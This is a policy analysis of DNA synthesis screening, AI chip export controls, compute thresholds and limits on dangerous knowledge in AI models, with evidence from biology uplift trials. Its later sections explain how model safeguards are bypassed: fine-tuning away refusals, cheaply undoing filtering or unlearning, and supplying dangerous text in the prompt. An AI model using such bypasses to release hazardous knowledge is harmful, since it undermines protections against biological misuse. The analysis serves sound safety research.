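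Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole American market. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening in June, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to comply with such a law. The manufacturers' support is easier to understand because a general rule would also bind their cheaper competitors. The AI companies may be right to support screening, but they also have an interest in it, since it puts part of the burden of preventing misuse on others.

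The European Commission included screening in the biotechnology law it proposed in December 2025, as the American advocacy group ARI (2026) noted. The European Parliament and member governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes binding. Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asked providers to screen orders and customers but did not require it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign providers that want American customers would have to meet American requirements. This effect depends on the size of the American market and would be weaker for providers that sell mainly elsewhere.

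The Australia Group addresses the same technology through export controls. It set up an advisory body on synthetic biology in 2008, and its lists now cover genetic elements from listed pathogens and automated synthesis machines above a stated level of performance. In 2021 members added software that is made for those machines and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A company may therefore need a licence to send such a program abroad even if it ships no hardware. But the entry covers only software for listed machines and does not restrict the sequence data.

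## Advanced chips as a physical chokepoint for AI

An AI model is a file of numbers that, like a genetic sequence, does nothing without physical equipment. Developers train the most powerful models on thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. The United States has restricted exports of these chips since 2022, and some researchers want governments to base AI controls on them, much as nuclear regimes focus on uranium and plutonium.

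### How chips compare with nuclear goods

The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the supply of reactors. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia, an American company, dominates chip design. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary that opposes nuclear-style controls on AI, accepts all of this but calls the concentration temporary, because Chinese companies may learn to make comparable chips and export controls give them a reason to try.

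A developer that cannot buy the best chips can use a larger number of older ones. This takes more electricity and engineering work, but a bomb-maker short of fissile material has no similar fallback.

Chips should be easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects and do not stick to the inside of pipes, so an inspector could expect records to match the stock exactly. But no international body keeps such records, and chips are hard to find once they are no longer tracked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Sastry and colleagues, points out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity, which may help intelligence agencies find it, but its power consumption does not show who is using the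 chips or for what.

The biggest weakness of chips as a chokepoint is that they have so many legitimate users. Online shops, banks, hospitals and universities all have ordinary uses for AI chips, so officials who license them will see far more innocent orders than suspicious ones.

### What chip controls can limit

Controls on chips can limit who trains powerful models. They can also limit who runs them on a large scale, because serving millions of users takes many chips. But they cannot limit the information users get from a released model, because a chatbot runs on chips in a company's data centre and its users do not need to buy any.

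Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Chip controls then affect only how many copies people can run. Hatz notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, but a developer has to train a model only once.

Chip controls are therefore better suited to slowing a rival government or company than to stopping one person from misusing a model that already exists. Preventing such misuse requires other measures, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the model.

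### From chips to model weights and back

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued its first broad rule on AI chips. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes controls on advanced chips, on computers containing them, and on goods meant for supercomputers or chip-making in China and other highly controlled countries. BIS also expanded its foreign direct product rules, which require an American licence for some goods made abroad with American technology, and so gave the US government some control over chips made in Taiwan.

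In December 2024, BIS tightened controls on chip-making equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need a licence for American goods. The stated goal was to impair China's ability to make its own advanced chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Like the older exemption for technology in the public domain, the limit to closed models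 left out information that anyone could already download.

Industry and American allies protested the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026 and deleted the export classification for model weights. Because nobody enforced the rule, it provides no evidence about whether licensing weights would work.

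### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Under the earlier chip rules, a Chinese company that could not import restricted chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in another country. BIS moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's new term for AI, says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

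*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the company's parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Officials decide each application on its merits. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

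Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an American measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as a single data centre.

Legally, the licence is still for the chips, although news reports have described the rule as treating remote access as an export. If a data centre bought its chips for another purpose and later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, that change of use also needs a licence. Data centres already serving such companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future purchases.

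BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions.

Like catch-all controls on nuclear exports, the rule depends on what the exporter knows about the end user, and like the nuclear supplier guidelines, it continues to apply after delivery. But while the IAEA sends inspectors to safeguarded plants, BIS relies on data centres to find out who owns their customers. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions and tighter licensing.

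The rule may still change, since BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Congress may also impose stricter chip controls, which members were considering in early December 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

### Smuggling, rented chips and slower releases

Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be roughly a million chips if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. It would also be over a thousand times the number needed to make one data centre's service "significant" under the new rule.

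That is a large leak, but it does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them.

The best-known case involves Moonshot, a Chinese developer whose Kimi K3 model impressed American competitors in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. He said it had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. If the accusation is true, the controls failed to keep the chips from Moonshot, but Blackford's question about why Iran and Libya needed Khan also applies. Moonshot would hardly have taken legal and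 commercial risks for American chips if Chinese chips were as good and as easy to get.

Moonshot appears to expect that losing access to rented chips would slow it down. It usually puts out a major release every six months, but unnamed sources said the company expected that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it lost its overseas computing access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

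This forecast is about a complete cut-off, though, and the November rule allows licences and does not restrict smaller amounts of computing power. Chinese companies will also adapt. SemiAnalysis thinks they may train models in China and run them overseas.

SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in the rule's first few weeks, so data centres evidently took the rule seriously. But the figure measures lost sales as much as lost capacity for Chinese developers, and some of the delayed business may go ahead once companies have licences.

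### Distillation

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and Kratsios accepted that legitimate distillation is fair. He objected that Moonshot did it covertly and on a large scale, switching between means of access to avoid detection.

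The accusation matters for chip policy because a company that distils a rival's model gets some of the benefit of the chips its rival used, without importing anything. If Kratsios is right about Moonshot, stricter chip controls alone would leave that route open. The sources quoted by The Business Times see both the chip controls and a crackdown on distillation as threats to Chinese model development.

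Distillation is also hard to control through licensing, because each answer may be harmless on its own and the company sending the questions may look like any other customer. An AI company can check who its customers are and watch for suspicious patterns of use, which is much closer to checking end users than to inspecting goods. A company that distills another's model still needs chips to train and run its own, and it has to wait for someone else to build the stronger model.

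### How better algorithms weaken a compute threshold

If a rule applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, developers who find more efficient methods can build equally capable models that fall below the threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures this kind of software progress by how much less compute developers need to reach the same capability.

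Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the requirement falls. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on compute in this way:

C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability and F is the number of operations used in training. The constant k shows how much capability increases with compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of LLaMA models. Each family used one training recipe, so the differences within it should have come from compute and not from better methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

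exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain could range from none to fiftyfold, depending on which family supplies k. The formula also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year.

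If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today, and the number needed falls by a factor of six each year, then in two years it would take one thirty-sixth as many, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

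The threshold in the remote-access rule is 760 H100s. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. At this rate of decline in the computation required, the same chips could reach the same capability two years later in about three and a half months. Nuclear controls have never had to deal with a comparable decline. If the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium had fallen at the same rate, it would be about 220 grams after two years.

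### Claude models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. The January 2025 rule on model weights set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so even if it had survived, it would not have covered most of that year's Claude models.

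Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same lesson for regulation. Anthropic had supported a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point in California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs for models from large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That expected burden makes the recommendation more credible, although the disclosure is also good publicity for Anthropic's efficiency.

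With a sixfold gain each year, however, cutting a threshold to a tenth offsets only about 15 months of progress. Regulators would have to keep lowering it, and each cut would cover more models that pose little danger.

Another option is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but warned that this loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

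Anthropic would prefer to combine several tests that measure, among other things, what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring and how much they contribute to building new AI systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. Such tests come closer to measuring the danger than a count of operations. But they need the developer's cooperation, whereas an outsider can estimate computing power from chips and electricity.

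The figures alarmed some people who favour international agreements. One of them, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called them "really bad news" for plans that rely on verifying compute. One such plan would let researchers publish their algorithms freely because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If powerful models need less compute than people thought, there may be many more such clusters than inspectors could watch. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, and that the strongest ones may have used more compute.

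Chips remain important even as training gets cheaper, because better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips, which can therefore stay ahead. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 points a year without any increase in compute. On those figures, a developer that kept up with the algorithms but never used more compute would progress a little more than half as fast as the leaders.

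In two years it would still gain about 0.6 points, slightly more than the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Chip controls could therefore keep a rival behind for as long as the suppliers cooperate, but they can only delay the spread of a particular dangerous capability.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually point out that both have civilian and military uses and could do harm on a global scale. Some works in Hatz's review use the comparison to propose policy. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's speech, proposes that states regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and restrict key inputs to states that stay outside the arrangement. Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on hardware. Sastry and colleagues apply the logic of controlling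 inputs to AI but warn that the release of model weights could undermine it.

The AI Frontiers commentary objects that AI is useful in nearly every industry, that it has no input as scarce as plutonium, and that its strategic value grows gradually, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

Because AI has many uses, controls will burden many legitimate buyers. Control is still possible, since the Australia Group has for decades controlled fermenters, which also have many uses, but biological controls have had a weaker record than nuclear ones.

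One company dominates production of the best chips, so suppliers can withhold them for now, at least in large quantities. The claim about scarcity therefore goes too far. The falling compute requirement is a better reason to doubt chip controls, because it would weaken them even if nobody else learned to make the chips.

Because the value of chips grows gradually with their number, a smuggled shipment helps a developer only a little, and controls can do some good even if some chips get through. But no particular level of AI capability is equivalent to acquiring a nuclear weapon, so it is much harder for governments to agree on what to prevent.

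Hatz offers another defense of the analogy, that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic competition, examples of what not to do, and precedents for ambitious ideas such as international ownership of a key resource. This is a good reason to study the history, but it does not show that nuclear policies would work for AI. Hatz's review also covers only works that use nuclear cases to make recommendations about AI, so it provides little evidence of how many researchers accept the comparison.

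Boudreaux and colleagues conclude in their review that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal based on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. The NPT became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. American chip controls are openly meant to hold China back, and they offer it nothing like the access to peaceful technology that Article IV of the NPT promised to states without nuclear weapons.

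## Restricting what AI models know, and guarding the materials a user would need

Chip controls do little to stop someone from misusing a model that already exists. Developers can make misuse harder by limiting the information a model contains or gives out. Governments can also guard the materials a user would need to act on that information, as they did with chemical weapons precursors. People who worry about biological weapons disagree about which approach deserves more effort. Since 2025, researchers have produced much better evidence about how well limits on a model's information work.

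### Four ways to limit dangerous knowledge

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when developers train it on a huge collection of text. They can filter out documents on dangerous subjects beforehand. If a model has already learned the material, they can try unlearning, which adjusts the model's weights to suppress that knowledge.

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and restrict access to it. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run monitors, usually smaller models called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers. They can also vet users and give the full version of a model only to people with a good reason to have it, such as vaccine researchers.

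| Measure | What the developer changes | Cost in useful ability | After the weights are published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The training text | Small in most tests, and greatest in neighbouring subjects | Lasts longest, but further training can restore the knowledge |
| Unlearning | The trained weights | Can damage related abilities | A little further training usually undoes it |
| Refusals and monitors | The model's behaviour and the service around it | Some harmless requests fail | Users can train away refusals and run the model without monitors |
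| Vetted access | Who gets which version | Legitimate users without approval lose out | Ends for any version that is published |

Publishing the weights matters so much because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on text they choose.

Refusals and monitors are imperfect even while a company keeps the weights private. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a determined attacker may still get past them, and they are hard to make robust without making the model worse at harmless requests. In a 2026 study, novices used AI models for biology tasks on a computer. Scale AI, which took part in the research, reports that nearly 90 per cent of them said the models' safeguards were no meaningful barrier to getting dual-use information.

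But a monitor can also warn the company about a user, much as an odd order can alert a chemical supplier. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude for worrying biological research and the company stepped in. Gounder complains that no law required Anthropic to step in. If the scientists had run a published model on their own computers, no company would have seen the conversations.

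Vetted access is the closest of the four to an export licence, because someone has to judge whether the end user is genuine and the stated purpose is plausible. As with licences, that person may approve a front organisation or reject a legitimate researcher at a little-known institute.

### What the filtering experiments found

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Some models got the full text and others got filtered versions. The researchers drew up a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on worrying areas of biology and used it to flag training documents for filtering. More than 90 per cent of the training text passed this check. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining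 documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored about half of them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to knowledge relevant to weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance in a format that made it harder to guess the answers from the wording of the options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

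The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning far better than models that had gone through unlearning. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models treated by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, so a user might remove it by accident. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not increase their dangerous knowledge.

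This resistance is still cheap to overcome. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of these 10,000-step attacks would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text may be the real bottleneck, because the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous text should be harder to put together. If they are right, filtering makes a dataset of such text something like a chokepoint, at least until someone leaks one.

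Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained matching models with and without it. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop on ordinary tests. Since random guessing would score 25 per cent, Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction:

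(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the experiment shows little about how filtering would affect a model with a lot of dangerous knowledge. It also did not test fine-tuning. Choosing a filter proved difficult, because the classifier that did best on artificial test documents was no help on real ones. Adding that classifier as a second check slightly raised the model's score on dangerous questions.

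Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the rest of an article that contained a dangerous passage. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping biology. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions and slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models that worry people are far larger than these.

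Maiwald and colleagues got a less comforting result with protein language models, which learn from protein sequences and help biologists predict what a mutation will do. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. Performance fell on viral proteins but barely changed on others, and again the effect grew with the size of the model. But restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues' hope about scarce training text doesn't apply here, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may also be necessary to control access to the models or the data. However, they measured how well the models made predictions, which doesn't show how much harm anyone could do with them.

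### One model with removable knowledge

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps, so a company that wanted one version for virologists and another for the public would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that needs only one. GRAM adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the model does so only some of the time. Most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module, which the company can switch off for ordinary users and leave on for vetted ones. With four modules, each on or off, one training run gives 16 possible versions.

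In tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering. It worked much better when the researchers had labelled only half of the training text, because a filter lets through everything that nobody has labelled. In that case, a complete model would need 60 per cent of the normal training to do as well on the forbidden subject as GRAM with the module off, and 85 per cent to do as well as the filtered model. Real training collections are full of unlabelled text, so tolerance of missing labels may be GRAM's most useful property.

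GRAM also withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the simulated attacker had only half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The largest model had 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any of its products. *DETER* (2026) explores another alternative, using the dangerous text during training to make it harder for the model to learn that subject later.

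Outsiders know little about how much AI companies filter their training data. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had disclosed filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of a model whose weights it published. But Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for particular harms to future work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates filtering among the most durable defences for published models. It also warns that researchers have not established which training text produces which abilities, so developers cannot be sure what to remove.

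### When the user supplies the information

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Someone with the right documents, or a model connected to a search engine, could therefore bypass much of the filter without fine-tuning.

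Circuit breaking did better here because it made models bad at using dangerous text even when the text was in the prompt. Circuit breaking and filtering together protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. None of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the dangerous text.

Filtering works best against information that is hard to find, and it protects less where the difficulty lies in understanding what is already public. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the information, the person could have found it without a model. This is true of a single fact, but a model with good general knowledge is good at explaining and combining papers, so it could still help someone who has ten papers and cannot understand them.

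A company that keeps its weights private can use this weakness to its advantage. It could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a restricted library only when a vetted user is asking. The company would then guard a collection of documents, and it could withdraw access later.

### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

The case for restricting knowledge depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. By early 2025, models were answering biology questions better than many experts. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But it was unclear whether such a model would help a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

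Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Their only training was in safety and, beforehand, in how to use AI models.

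Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the central sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far from statistically significant.

With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents were also far too optimistic about the novices, predicting that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it.

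The details suggest that the models helped somewhat. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

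Earlier laboratory trials were too small to show much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic, with eight participants, that found no evidence of uplift. In another trial it lists, with ten participants, the AI group did better, but there were too few people for the difference to be meaningful.

Novices gained much more from models when working on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the study that Scale AI took part in, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on several tests they did better than experts. However, only ten people attempted the written and multiple-choice questions, and the other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The tests also required no laboratory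 work, such as pipetting.

Both of the 2026 studies used models from 2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is best read as a measure of what a beginner could do with AI in the summer of 2025.

### Is the tacit part still tacit?

An obvious explanation for the laboratory result is that models can pass on explicit knowledge but not manual skill. This would fit the interviews with former weapons scientists, who stressed how much their work depended on practice. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. People in the AI group also rated the models as less useful at the end than in the second week.

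Other findings from the trial don't fit this explanation. Experts had expected beginners to find growing cells difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a practised eye, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. Many novices got stuck assembling DNA, which was partly a problem of explicit knowledge. They had to choose the right fragments and reagents, and the models' suggestions were often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent, but that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Some of what looked like a lack of skill in 2025 may therefore have been the result of bad advice, which developers are making more accurate for ordinary commercial reasons.

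Automation can also remove the need for some skills. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences, so nobody needed to learn to pipette. But somebody has to buy such a robot, so automation could shift part of the difficulty from acquiring tacit knowledge to obtaining goods, which governments have more practice controlling.

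Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience was never much protection, since basic laboratory skills are enough for some kinds of misuse. Their long experience at the bench makes them good judges of what is hard, but they may underestimate how hard it is for beginners. The success rates of about 6 per cent in the trials of novices suggest that beginners still find the whole sequence very difficult, but the trials show much less about people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with a basic university education in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

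### Guard the materials or restrict the knowledge?

People who would prioritize controls on materials argue that knowledge will spread whatever the leading developers do. One company's filter has no effect on another's model, and a single capable model with published weights is enough to make available what every other developer withholds. Controls on materials work against anyone who has to buy those materials, whether the buyer learned from a chatbot, from a textbook or during a doctorate. They also leave scientists free to ask questions.

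The opposing argument is that those controls have gaps. DNA screening is still incomplete, many dangerous organisms occur in nature, and laboratories everywhere use the same equipment. If materials are that easy to get, a lack of knowledge may be the main protection, and an AI model that patiently answers every question would remove it. Books and papers have long been public without doing so, because a reader who gets stuck usually stays stuck. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so restrictions are practical to enforce, as American encryption controls were when a few companies sold most of the world's software.

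An invented example shows how much each argument depends on the other side's facts. Suppose an attacker needs only knowledge and materials, must have both, and has independent chances of getting each. The risk is then one chance multiplied by the other. Suppose also that a model raises the attacker's chance of having the knowledge from 10 to 60 per cent.

| | Gets materials 5% of the time | Gets materials 50% of the time |
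|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge 10% of the time | 0.5% | 5% |
| Has the knowledge 60% of the time | 3% | 30% |
| Risk added by the model | 2.5 points | 25 points |

The same AI model adds ten times as much risk where materials are poorly guarded as where they are well guarded. People can reasonably worry little about what chatbots explain if they believe suppliers catch nearly every bad order, but not if they believe suppliers catch only half.

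The example also shows why arguing over which measure is better can be unhelpful. Guarding materials well cuts the risk from 30 per cent to 3, and restricting knowledge cuts it from 30 per cent to 5. Whichever comes first removes most of the risk, leaving less for the other to remove. But the model multiplies the risk by six in both columns, and even the smaller increase, 2.5 points, would be alarming if the result could be an epidemic.

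The sixfold increase is much larger than anything the laboratory trial supports. If a model made success only 1.4 times as likely, it would raise the 10 per cent to 14 per cent, adding 0.2 percentage points to the risk where materials are well guarded and 2 points where they are not. But the 1.4 estimate was for 2025 models and single tasks. Hong and colleagues also gave their participants a stocked laboratory, so the trial tested only the knowledge half of the calculation.

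Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because a model that explains the science may also help with planning and purchasing. If it also raised the chance of getting materials from 5 to 10 per cent, the total risk would be 6 per cent instead of 3. Refusals and monitors that cover purchasing questions would then protect the material controls too.

The best mix also depends on the attacker. Limits on models do nothing about a trained microbiologist who already has the knowledge, such as the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. For someone like that, the risk depends only on the chance of getting the materials. A government can hire experts and may make its own materials, so neither measure is likely to stop it. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off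 information and materials may block a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Restrictions on models are therefore aimed at a fairly narrow group of unknown size, those who want to cause harm and are held back mainly by not knowing how.

### Harms that need no special material

For a cyberattack, the chance of getting the materials is close to 100 per cent, since the attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. In the invented example, raising the chance of having the knowledge from 10 to 60 per cent would therefore add 50 percentage points to the risk. No supplier could block the attack by refusing an order, so stopping it depends on the model, its monitors and the target's defences.

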